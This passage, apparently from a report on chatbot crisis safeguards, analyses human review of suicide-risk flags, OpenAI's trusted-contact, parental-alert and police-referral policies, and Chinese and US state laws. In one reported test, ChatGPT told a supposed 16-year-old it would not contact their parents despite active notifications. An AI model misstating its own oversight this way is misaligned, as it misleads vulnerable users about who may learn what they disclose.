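A general language model scored higher, at 0.56, when its instructions defined each level in clinical terms. The same psychiatrist wrote the instructions and the labels, which may have helped the model's ratings match the labels. The model still put many posts at the wrong level. A service that automatically gave a fixed response to each level would sometimes call for emergency help when the user needed a conversation, or the reverse.

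### What a reviewer adds

Having reviewers check flags before the service does anything drastic can raise the share that are correct. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the correct flags and dismiss 90% of the false ones, and their mistakes are independent of the software's. Of the 7,960 flags in the starting case, they pass on 1,350 correct ones and about 650 false ones, which raises the PPV from 19% to 68%. Under the invented values above, that is enough to justify a message to a relative but not a police visit. The reviewers also dismiss 150 people who are in danger.

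The improvement depends on reviewers noticing things that the software missed. In one of Byun and colleagues' test dialogues, a user mentions bandages and old and fresh cuts. Five of six language models labelled this as ongoing self-harm. The clinicians marked it as an early warning because the user had not yet said what caused the cuts.

A reviewer, unlike a classifier, can also be held accountable. Reviewers can record why they called a relative and explain it to the user afterwards, and they can lose the authority to make such calls if they were careless. But this accountability does little good if the company gives them a few minutes per case and no power to override the software.

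### When experts disagree

Reviewers' reliability is limited by the judgements they have to make, and clinicians agree on some of these much more than on others. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Agreement can be high when reviewers judge severity against clear written definitions. Two other psychiatrists independently rated 20 of Krishnan and colleagues' posts without a practice round. The three psychiatrists' ratings never differed by more than one level, and kappa was at least 0.94. However, this version of kappa penalises near misses only lightly, and all three worked in the same hospital department. In the Ash audit, two psychologists agreed on 332 of 343 judgements about whether a conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm and whether the chatbot had offered crisis resources.

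Clinicians agree less about when a danger begins or what to do about it. Byun and colleagues report kappas of 0.51 to 0.75 for the messages their experts labelled as crises. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters assessed 94 items from chatbot conversations, with a kappa of 0.79 for the category of problem but 0.59 for a criterion about crisis resources. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time about whether a chatbot's reply in a sensitive conversation was desirable. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, reports that clinicians' safety ratings of individual turns were unreliable.

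More training may not remove these differences. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations about adolescent mental health, clinicians still disagreed after two sessions meant to align their ratings. One difficulty was how actively a chatbot should ask about risk without introducing worries the teenager had not raised. This disagreement is partly about values, so a clearer definition of risk would not settle it.

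The outcome may depend on which reviewer is on shift. One reviewer might message a relative about a conversation that another would dismiss. Written definitions can reduce differences in how reviewers rate severity, but the company also has to decide how cautious reviewers should be.

### Deference, fatigue and distress

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement when one's own would have been better. A reviewer who opens a case marked "high risk of suicide" may read an ambiguous joke in that light. Suppose reviewers still recognise 90% of the correct flags but now dismiss only half of the false ones. The PPV after review is then 29% instead of 68%, which is too low to justify messaging a relative, although the company can still say that a person checked every case.

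Reviewers can also miss real alarms. When four out of five flags are false, they may come to expect false alarms and read too quickly. At the lower estimate of specificity, 15 out of 16 flags are false.

Hiding the software's result from reviewers at first is a simple precaution. In *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians recorded their own judgements before they saw the automated result. A live service could do the same by giving reviewers the conversation without a risk score. Reviewers would still know that the software had flagged the conversation, unless the company mixed in unflagged ones.

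An expert rechecked the human labels in Byun and colleagues' Reddit benchmark, but only for the 131 posts where they differed from those of GPT and Claude. This was a less obvious kind of deference to the models, because the expert could correct human mistakes that the models had avoided but not mistakes the models had also made. A company that audits its reviewers only when they overrule the software would miss shared mistakes in the same way, and would also teach reviewers that agreeing with the software is safer.

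The workload can impair reviewers' judgement. Each of the 33 reviewers in the starting case would read 48 flagged conversations a day. Scult and colleagues warn that people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. That warning applies here, although real cases are far more common in a queue of flags than in unfiltered conversation.

About nine of the 48 would come from people at acute risk, and many of the others would describe grief, abuse or self-harm. Reading this every day may distress reviewers or numb them, and either could affect their decisions. Reviewers in a mass-market service may also never learn what happened to someone they were worried about. Neither the Sona study nor the Ash audit reports how the work affected its clinicians. A company could limit each person's hours on such material, rotate them to other work and pay for counselling, but all of these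 would raise the number of staff above 33.

### Finding what the software missed

One Ash user had explained a private code to the chatbot, in which shapes stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours showed how strong they were. When the user later wrote only in this code, the safety classifier did not flag the messages. The chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources, but a reviewer who relied on the classifier's flags would not have seen the conversation.

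Random sampling, which the Ash audit used, can turn up missed cases. If reviewers find none among *n* unflagged conversations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For a sample of 600, the limit is 0.5%, which is too high to be reassuring. In the starting case, 0.5% of the 992,000 unflagged users would be almost 5,000 people, more than three times the number assumed to be at risk.

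To show that the software missed fewer than 150 people a week, reviewers would have to read nearly 20,000 unflagged conversations and find no missed cases. At ten minutes per conversation, this would take 83 people one week. A smaller team could do it over several months, provided the software and its users stayed much the same during that time.

Reviewers can save time by sampling conversations that the software almost flagged. Stamatis and colleagues ran their language model four times on each conversation. In September 2025, clinicians reviewed conversations that at least one run had flagged and Ash's separate classifier had not. They read 276 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 45. The false alarms took more clinician time than the company could sustain, so for the December sample it required three flags out of four. Clinicians then read 68 conversations and confirmed 35.

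The September data suggest that the stricter rule did little damage. Of 318 conversations with only one or two flags, none involved someone at risk who had received no crisis resources. But sampling near misses would not catch a message that the software classed as harmless all four times, as it might one written in private code, so a service also needs some purely random sampling. Capacity, rather than a judgement about acceptable risk, determined the stricter rule. A company in that position should at least work out what the new threshold might miss, as Stamatis and colleagues did.

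### Second readers and faster queues

A second reviewer helps with disagreement and carelessness, but the best way to use one depends on what action the service is considering. Suppose again that each reviewer is right 90% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. If the service acts when either reviewer sees danger, it reaches 1,485 of the 1,500 people at risk, with about 1,230 false alarms. If it acts only when both see danger, it reaches 1,215 people with about 65 false alarms, for a PPV of 95%. The first rule is suitable for sending a supportive message, but the second is the only arrangement so far that exceeds the 85% PPV needed for a police visit.

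Requiring agreement would also take about eight more full-time reviewers instead of another 33, because the second reader needs to see only the 2,000 or so cases that the first has passed on. Checking the first reader's dismissals as well would take about 25 more. The figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, but two reviewers who have the same training, see the same risk score and are equally tired will often be wrong together. An urgent case also cannot wait until a second reader is available, so a service might let one reviewer send a supportive message immediately and require two for anything more intrusive.

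In a tiered queue, the software ranks flags by apparent severity, and reviewers start with the most serious. The person in Case A who names Friday and describes a plan should not have to wait behind hundreds of people who wrote that work was killing them. Tiering reduces the total workload only if the company stops reviewing the lowest tier and leaves those users with an automatic prompt.

A review queue is useful only if its cases are ranked accurately. In Krishnan and colleagues' test, OpenAI's moderation tool put too many posts in the top category. When nearly every case is marked urgent, reviewers reach the most urgent ones no sooner than they would in an unsorted queue. A person who only hints at a plan may be placed in the lowest tier, where nobody reads the conversation until the planned day has passed. Reviewers could reduce that danger by reading a random sample from the bottom of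 the queue each day, and the software could move a case up when the user writes again.

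## Human review in mass-market chatbots: who is told

When an alert about a Sona user came in, a clinician phoned that user. OpenAI describes no such call for ChatGPT. Its reviewers can instead tell someone other than the user about a safety concern, which is called third-party notification. Alerts about adults go to a person they chose, alerts about teenagers go to a parent, and threats to somebody else can go to the police. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates technology for children.

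### Trusted Contact, step by step

An adult with a personal account nominates one person in the settings. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation that explains the role and includes the user's name and email address. The person has a week to accept. If they decline or do not reply, the feature stays off and the user can invite someone else.

ChatGPT takes the next step only if automated monitoring detects that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger. Before anyone has read the chat, it tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. OpenAI says that if the user does not get this warning, no reviewer will receive the conversation and the contact will not be notified.

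A small team then reviews the conversation, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers think the concern is serious, the contact gets the short notice, without a transcript, by email, text, WhatsApp or in ChatGPT. The notice includes a request to check in with the user and a statement that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe.

Warning the user first gives them a chance to call their friend before OpenAI does. It also shows them the software's false alarms, including those a reviewer later dismisses. In the previous section's starting case, where 19% of flags were right, about four out of five warnings would go to people who were not at acute risk. Each would learn that a stranger might soon read their conversation. OpenAI does not say whether it tells them afterwards what the reviewer decided.

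The user can remove the contact at any time, and ChatGPT notifies the contact of the removal. According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, the user has to remove the person and invite them again to correct a phone number. OpenAI does not explain whether removing someone after the warning appears would stop a notice already under review. The contact can also withdraw, but OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* says removal through its support team may take up to a week.

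OpenAI developed the feature with advice from clinicians and the American Psychological Association. The association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, argued that choosing a trusted person in advance can make it easier to reach out. This is a plausible reason to offer the feature, but not evidence that the notices work. In its launch post and help pages, OpenAI does not report how many people have enrolled, how many notices it has sent, how many were mistaken or how often reviewers met the one-hour target.

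Under the starting case's assumptions, 10 million enrolled users would require about 330 full-time reviewers. The phrase "small team" therefore suggests that either far fewer people have enrolled or the software flags far fewer conversations than that case assumed. A filter that flags fewer conversations would spare many users a needless warning, but would probably also miss more people in danger.

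### Alerts to parents

OpenAI launched parental alerts in September 2025, about eight months before Trusted Contact. A parent and a teenager first have to link their accounts, and either can send the invitation. Alerts are then on by default. Either can end the link, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists three reasons for alerting a parent: a serious concern about self-harm, signs of disordered eating that could endanger health, and the closure of the teenager's account over violence. Trained reviewers check the first two kinds of alert before they go out, but the process for closed accounts may differ. The parent learns the type of concern but cannot read the conversation. The alerts stop once ChatGPT recognises that the teenager has turned 18, and after that nobody is alerted unless the user sets up a trusted contact.

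Common Sense Media tested the alerts between July and September 2026. Its testers created more than a dozen free accounts, linked each to a parent account, and posed as teenagers in crisis for a few minutes to an hour. They wrote openly about suicide, cutting and purging. None of the parent accounts received an alert.

The only alerts came from two accounts that testers had used for weeks. On the first, alerts arrived three hours and three days after the first disclosure that called for crisis help. On the second, two alerts arrived within an hour of testing on the relevant topic. Neither of these gave the time of the conversation, and no more followed, although the testers kept writing about suicide and eating disorders.

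Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how alarming a message is. The test does not settle this, because the accounts that produced alerts also differed from the rest in other ways. They were paid, while the accounts that produced no alerts were free. OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and some of the accounts without alerts had not been linked that long. Others had, so the delay does not explain every missing alert. It is also unclear whether the software failed to flag the conversations or reviewers dismissed them.

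Alerts also depend on OpenAI identifying the user as a teenager. It estimates age with software, but testers who had registered as 19-year-olds sent about 1,000 messages over seven days without being moved to the teenage version, even after saying they were 13. In another test, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it would not contact their parents, although parental notifications were on. A teenager who believed this could disclose suicidal thoughts without knowing that a parent might hear about them.

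### How the police referral policy changed

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. If the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI might refer the case to the police. The company was not referring self-harm cases, "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

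OpenAI was under pressure to intervene more. That same month, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). But many people were angry to learn that staff might read their chats and report them to the police, as Al-Sibai reported for the technology site Futurism.

By then OpenAI had made the decision that later drew the most scrutiny to its threshold for police referrals. In June 2025 its software flagged an account, and a reviewer considered whether to refer the user to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the user, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. The user later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described these events in a February 2026 letter to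 Canada's AI minister. Families of the victims of a school shooting in the province have since sued the company, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

According to the letter, a case could now meet the threshold even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary says the work on these criteria took place several months before the letter, so the meeting with Canadian ministers that week did not prompt it. After the meeting, OpenAI promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, periodic checks of its detection thresholds and better detection of banned users who return.

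The last promise addressed a second failure. The attacker had opened another ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. Banning someone closes one account and may make them harder to monitor. If nobody outside the company knows about the danger, a ban may do little to reduce it.

By April 2026, OpenAI said that it notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk. Its earlier wording was that it "may" refer an imminent threat against others. In July it began to alert linked parents when it closed a teenager's account over violence. In October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if someone seemed fixated on violence, and that OpenAI might pause the account after several such chats (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

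OpenAI's April 2026 policy still provides for notifying the police only when others are at risk. For an adult who may harm themselves, it describes crisis resources, encouragement to seek help and, if the user opts in, a trusted contact. There may be an exception for teenagers. The news report *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* says OpenAI could notify the police of an imminent threat to a teenager's life if it could not reach a parent.

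An adult's messages about suicide could also reach the police if the police asked for them. OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2025) allows emergency disclosure when the company believes in good faith that a person is in danger of death or serious injury. This could cover a missing person who is thought to be suicidal, because the wording is not limited to danger to others. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Its report for the previous six months lists 10 emergency requests and says that OpenAI disclosed data in response to one. These government requests are separate from the referrals that OpenAI makes on its own initiative.

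### More than 200 referrals, out of how many?

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced in a post that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. The company did not say which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

Two hundred referrals in 13 weeks is about 15 a week, or roughly one for every 65 million weekly users. Referrals are rare, but readers would need to know how many of the people referred were dangerous to work out what share of referrals were right, and how many cases reviewers investigated but did not refer to judge the threshold. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's account was one of those unreferred cases in 2025. A comparison with an earlier quarter would also be hard to interpret, since an increase could come from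 more threats, better detection or a lower threshold.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One was about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer left custody on August 13 after 54 days, on condition that he wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. His detention must have begun around June 20, so the referral came before the third quarter and is not one of the 200.

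If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The farmer's lawyer denies the accusation and argues that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not check whether he was answering a question, continuing a story or responding to a suggestion from the chatbot. OpenAI's reviewers assess a flag in the context of the conversation, and the police need that context at least as much.

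OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised "relevant data" but, as Rijo notes, has not committed to publishing error rates or referrals by country. The October post also gave no numbers for banned accounts, paused accounts or chats that ChatGPT ended, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

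### The three designs compared

| | Trusted Contact | Parental alert | Police referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees beforehand | The adult user and the contact | The teenager and the parent, by linking accounts | No separate agreement |
| Trigger | A serious concern about suicide | Serious self-harm, disordered eating, or an account closed over violence | An imminent and credible risk to others |
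| Who reads the chat | Trained reviewers | Trained reviewers, though the process for closed accounts may differ | Trained reviewers, then a deeper investigation |
| Warning to the user first | Yes | None described | None described |
| What the recipient learns | The user's name and that suicide came up | The type of concern and any account closure | No published rule |
| Speed | Target of under an hour | Target of an hour; two of four test alerts took longer | No published target |
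| Way to object | Remove the contact | End the link, which the parent will learn about | Appeal against an account ban |

All three are weakest in how they handle mistakes. OpenAI reviews appeals against enforcement decisions, so someone it has wrongly banned can get their account back. But it cannot undo a police visit or a message about suicide sent to a user's sister. OpenAI could send the recipient a correction and give the user an explanation, but it describes no procedure for either.

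Consent also differs more than the table suggests. An adult chooses who is told, while a teenager can link to only one parent and may have little choice about linking. In Common Sense Media's test, one invented teenager lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. The parental controls page does not explain what reviewers should do when the linked parent may be the danger.

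Other companies combine software and people differently. A Meta spokesperson said in Education Week (2025) that the company trained its AIs not to discuss self-harm or suicide with teenagers in age-inappropriate ways, and to connect them with expert resources. Those measures can work without a human reviewer, but the statement is too brief to show whether Meta also has one. Character.AI reported its number of moderators to eSafety, but that number does not show whether they read conversations about suicide or whom they may alert. Nomi had no dedicated safety staff, so it could hardly have offered review by trained people within an hour, day or night.

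Responding quickly is easier for a smaller service. Common Sense Media reports that when its testers disclosed similar crises to mental health apps for teenagers, a parent or guardian received a phone call within 15 minutes. Unlike an automated notice, a call also lets the parent ask questions.

### Case A at 18 and at 16

Suppose the user in Case A is an adult who has named their sister as a trusted contact. At 9 p.m. on Tuesday, they tell ChatGPT they will kill themselves on Friday and describe the plan. If the software flags this, ChatGPT warns them that it may notify the sister and encourages them to contact her. If the reviewer agrees that the danger is serious and OpenAI meets its target, the sister gets a notice before 10 p.m.

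The notice does not mention Friday or the plan. This may not matter if the sister calls at once. But if the user tells her they were only having a bad day, she has no way to check, and she might wait until the weekend to visit, which would be too late. OpenAI withholds the details to protect the user's privacy, and many people would be less willing to name a contact who might read what they wrote. When users enrol, the service could let them choose whether a notice may include a date or a stated plan.

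The user might also respond to the warning by removing their sister from the settings or writing that they were joking. A reviewer could read that claim in context and discount it, but OpenAI does not say whether removing the sister would stop the notice to her. If the user had never named a contact, there would be no one to alert. ChatGPT would offer a crisis line, and under its stated policy OpenAI would not send the police.

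If a 16-year-old writes the same message and their account is linked to their mother's, the mother may get a notice, which also leaves out the Friday deadline. The teenager did not choose her for this role as freely as the adult chose their sister, and cannot quietly remove her. This makes the alert harder to evade, which could save the teenager's life. But a teenager who wants to keep the plan from their mother could still avoid the alert by not telling the chatbot about it, using an account registered to an adult or talking to a different chatbot.

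A new link can also take a few hours to start working, so if the mother set it up at eight because she was already worried, an alert at nine might not reach her. OpenAI could reduce this danger by telling parents during setup when the alerts will begin.

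## What the law requires when a user is in distress

OpenAI decided for itself whom to alert about ChatGPT users, but lawmakers in China and several US states have made some responses to distress compulsory. Their rules involve three duties. A duty to refer requires the service to show the user where to get help, such as a crisis line. A duty of human takeover requires a person to replace the chatbot mid-conversation. A duty to notify requires the service to alert someone else, such as a relative. A user can ignore a referral or leave a chat after a person takes over, but may have no way to stop the service from notifying someone.

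### China's draft and final rules

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025). Under the draft, a service that detected a high risk to a user's life, health or property had to comfort the user, encourage them to seek help and offer a way to reach professionals. If a user clearly raised suicide or self-harm, a person had to take over the conversation, and the company had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

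The final measures, which five government agencies issued in April 2026, took effect on July 15. They no longer include the takeover requirement but keep the duty to notify. According to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, a company must intervene when a user is clearly in an extreme state that threatens their life or health, such as carrying out suicide or self-harm. It must take "necessary measures", such as providing assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), describes the same two steps.

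| | December 2025 draft | Measures in force |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive messages | Required | Required |
| Human takeover | Required when a user clearly raises suicide or self-harm | Not mentioned |
| Contact with a guardian or emergency contact | Required in the same situation | Required, and also after a major financial loss |
| Who must supply a contact | Minors and older people | Users in general |
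| Report to the authorities | Required if a user presents a major safety risk | No such duty for individual users |

A company could still choose human takeover as one of its "necessary measures". The rules also require enough staff and technology to manage content, in proportion to the service's size and the kind of users it has. But they do not require an employee to read a flagged conversation before the company contacts a relative, so a company could send the notice automatically. A technical standard may later fill in such details. China's cybersecurity standards committee had already called for submissions for one while the rules were in draft (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*).

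Emergency contact notification now covers far more people than the draft measures proposed. After the measures took effect, the journalist 钟一鸣 (2026) found in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* that companion apps including EVE and MoMood required adults to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Unlike OpenAI's voluntary trusted contact scheme, the Chinese measures do not require the contact's agreement. They also make no exception for users who object or whose contact is part of the danger. They impose a general duty to protect privacy but set no specific limit on what the company may disclose.

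The financial trigger is broad. It covers a user who is being defrauded, when a call to a relative might stop the next transfer, but it also covers someone who tells a companion that they have already lost their savings on a bad investment. Read literally, the law requires the company to notify the user's emergency contact, who may be the spouse from whom the user is hiding the loss. The draft had required notice of financial danger only for older users.

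The final measures are gentler than the draft in one respect. The draft required a company that found a major safety risk involving a user to limit or stop that person's service and report the matter to the authorities, which could have cut off someone in crisis. The corresponding article now covers major risks in the service itself and no longer requires a report.

If a company refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, the agencies can order it to stop the service and fine it up to 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000. The maximum doubles if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes actual harm. For a large company, the threat of having to stop the service matters much more than the fine.

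### Should a person take over the conversation?

The scholar Jeremy Daum objected to the draft's takeover clause. Singer and Sheehan report his argument that a stranger suddenly appearing in a sensitive conversation the user thought was private could make the situation worse. Someone who confided in a chatbot because they expected nobody to act might well close the app, and the service would lose its only contact with them. A mistaken takeover would also do more harm than a mistaken crisis message, since in Case B an employee would interrupt a user who is writing a ghost story to ask about suicide.

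Surprise is part of the problem, and a service could reduce it by explaining at sign-up that a person may join the conversation, repeating this when the danger arises, and asking whether the user would like to talk to someone. Some Sona users found it reassuring to hear from a clinician, but that contact came after the conversation had ended. An offer that the user can decline is also a weaker measure than the draft's takeover, which did not require the user's agreement.

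A trained person may also be better than the chatbot at exploring the risk, which was a weak point for the models in K-Bench. An employee could ask whether the user in Case A has the means to carry out the plan and whether anyone is with them tonight. This argument will weaken if models improve at asking such questions. It also assumes that the employee is suitably trained, though the draft did not specify any training.

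The draft also did not require the company to tell the user that a person had taken over. If an employee silently continued as the user's companion, the user would not see a stranger suddenly appear, but would be confiding in one without knowing it. That would also be hard to reconcile with the draft's requirement that services tell users they are talking to an AI.

The intrusion that worried Daum remains in the final measures. A relative may now learn of the crisis before an employee has spoken to the user. Some people would rather talk to a stranger than have their mother find out, and a trained person who talked to them might find no need to call her. Having an employee take over the conversation and notify a relative only if necessary could therefore expose the user less than notification alone. The draft did not offer that option either, because it required both the takeover and the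 notification.

A more practical objection is the number of staff required. In the earlier example of a service with a million weekly users, software flagged 7,960 people a week. If an employee spent half an hour talking to each of them, the conversations would take 3,980 hours a week, or about 100 full-time staff, compared with 33 to read the same flags. On average, 24 conversations would be going on at any moment. The draft's requirement that the user clearly raise suicide or self-harm would reduce the workload. If one flag in ten met that test, the service would need about ten staff, plus enough extra people to cover nights and busy periods, because users could not be left waiting for an hour as flags in a reviewer's queue can.

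### What US state laws require

The US laws concentrate on referral. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets out the provisions of three of them side by side.

| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Detection | Evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts | Evidence-based methods for detecting thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or intent | Reasonable methods, which must also cover eating disorders |
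| Referral | Crisis services, such as a hotline | The 988 line, or a youth line for people under 25 | Crisis resources, such as a hotline |
| If the user remains in distress | No further step specified | "Additional intervention" | No further step specified |
| Reporting the number of referrals | To the state each year, from July 2027 | In a public report each year | On the company's website and in its app |
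| Reminders for minors that they are talking to AI | Every three hours | Every three hours | Every hour |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, under the state's consumer protection law |

None of the three laws requires human review, a human takeover or a notice to a relative. Washington allows "automated or human-mediated responses", so an automatic message with a hotline number is enough. Oregon comes closest to requiring more. A company there must use clinical best practices to decide how its chatbot will provide additional intervention if someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Gluck notes that the law does not define additional intervention and that companies may wonder whether they have to take a more active role. But the AI companion itself provides the intervention, so the wording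 does not seem to require a human reviewer.

New York's law focuses on detecting suicidal thoughts, referring users to crisis services and reminding them that they are talking to a computer, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026).

Other states have followed. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by June 2026, though its list names only eleven: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. A bill in Hawaii was awaiting the governor's signature, and Arizona's governor had vetoed one. All the enacted laws require companies to make reasonable efforts to refer suicidal users to help. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this requirement to users who talk about harming others,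 and Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders.

How these laws define a companion determines whether they cover the chatbot a person confides in. California's and Washington's definitions are based on what a system can do, so they may include a general assistant that can sustain a relationship. Oregon's covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. An assistant that never asks such questions might not be covered. China's measures have a similar gap because they exclude work assistants and question-answering tools unless these involve continuing emotional interaction. Just Security points out that a writing assistant can become a confidant without being designed as one.

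The referral counts in these reports won't show how well a company identifies users at risk. A company that made 10,000 referrals may have had many suicidal users or an oversensitive filter. Two companies could report the same figure even if one had identified nearly all of its at-risk users and the other only half. To tell them apart, a state would need an audit of missed cases like the one at Ash, which none of the three laws requires.

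Lawsuits can uncover failures that don't show up in a count of referrals, but usually only after someone has been hurt. California and Oregon let people injured by a violation sue, and they can claim more than $1,000 if their losses are greater. This gives companies a reason to respond well to users in distress and some freedom in how they do it. China prescribes more of the measures in advance and relies on officials to enforce them. Singer and Sheehan note that nobody has tested either approach at scale.

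The provisions for minors go well beyond suicide. Washington will prohibit chatbots from encouraging minors to isolate themselves from family or friends, or to keep things from their parents. Oregon will prohibit messages that simulate loneliness or abandonment when a minor tries to leave. California's law has no comparable rules. Its duties toward minors apply only if the company knows the user is a minor, while Oregon's also apply if the company has reason to believe so. A teenager who mentions their homework every night might therefore get Oregon's protections without stating their age.

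European law has so far added little on users in distress. The EU's AI Act was due to require companion providers to disclose that their chatbots are not human from August 2, 2026, according to Duball in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. That duty applies whether or not the user is in distress.

### What Cases A and C would get

If the user in Case A tells a covered companion in California about the plan for Friday, the service should show them a crisis line. This can be done quickly and at any hour, without anyone else being notified, and it may be enough for a frightened person to call. But someone who has already decided not to ask for help can dismiss the message, and the company may still have met its duty to refer. Under Oregon's law, the service would have to be ready to do more if the user wrote about the plan again on Wednesday.

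In China, the company would also have to contact the person whose number the user gave at registration. This could save a user who refuses every offer of help. But someone who expects a call to their family may give a useless number or keep the plan to themselves. A company that relies on automatic notices might also alert the family of the writer in Case B.

The laws give less protection in the version of Case A where the user only hints at the plan. Finding a new home for the cat and repaying a brother do not clearly show a life-threatening state, the trigger for notification in China. The US duties apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, though Oregon's mention of "intent" may lead companies to look for less direct signs. Requiring evidence-based methods might help if it led companies to check whole conversations instead of single messages, but Gluck mentions no minimum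 accuracy in describing the California and Oregon laws.

Case C shows the limits of the US laws. The widowed adult has not mentioned suicide or self-harm, so no state's crisis protocol applies. Washington's rules against encouraging isolation and emotional dependence would protect a 16-year-old who talked to the same companion every night, but not this adult. Some states require services to remind adults every three hours that they are talking to AI, but the widowed adult presumably knows that already and may never talk for three hours at a stretch.

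China's measures do cover Case C. Services may not cater to users so excessively that the users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships are damaged, and companies may not aim to replace social contact. If a company notices signs of excessive dependence, it must remind the user with a pop-up or similar notice that the content comes from an AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind the user to watch the time. The draft would have required a reminder to take a break instead. These reminders leave the choice with the user, but they do not help the company learn whether the user wants fewer conversations or has lost friends they valued.

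The prohibition on inducing dependence could do more, because it concerns the company's conduct. A companion that told the widowed adult to ignore friends' calls would be an obvious target. A violation would be much harder to prove if the person had stopped answering them after the funeral and found the chatbot months later. The agencies may not even learn how common such cases are, because the required safety assessments do not treat emotional dependence as a separate category, according to Just Security.

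Fudan University researcher 辛艳艳 (2026) compares China's draft with the New York and California laws in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and attributes the difference between the countries to their assumptions about users. In this account, the US approach leaves adults to decide what relationship to have with a chatbot and bear the consequences, and intervenes only in extremes such as suicide. China's approach, by the same account, treats users as vulnerable in these relationships and tries to protect their ties to other people. The contrast is less sharp for minors, since Washington and Oregon also regulate how a chatbot may form a bond with them.

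A law could address dependence without deciding how close an adult should be to a companion. A 2026 commentary in the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报), *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案*, proposes that services give users separate, clear controls over the features that most affect the strength of the bond. The person in Case C could then make the companion less affectionate, or stop it from starting conversations, without giving it up. This would help someone who wants to cut back, but not someone who is content with the relationship or has never thought about it.

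The new rules affected some Chinese users much more than a pop-up would. The assistants Doubao and Qwen shut down their custom characters around the day the measures took effect, about ten days after announcing the closures. According to Just Security, some of the characters that users mourned were modelled on dead partners. The measures do not prohibit such companions for adults, and Doubao's owner directed its users to a separate companion app. But a widowed adult who had spent years shaping a character on Doubao would have lost it there, even if it was doing them no harm.

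## Harm caused by the safeguards themselves

Intervention harm is damage caused by a step meant to protect people. A refusal to continue, a scripted crisis message, a switch to a stricter model and a police visit can all cause it. A widowed user who lost a custom character on the Chinese assistant Doubao also suffered this harm, if Doubao closed its custom characters because of the new rules.

Harm from a safeguard is sometimes hard to identify. A user who is in tears after a refusal may have been close to tears before it, and one who is furious that night may be grateful a month later. The fair test is whether the safeguard left the person worse off than they would otherwise have been, which is rarely clear from a transcript alone. Safeguards can also harm people who never had a refusal or a visit. Someone who hears that a chatbot company alerts relatives may stop confiding in its chatbot,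 as Glasner and colleagues feared with Sona.

### A refusal from expectation to aftermath

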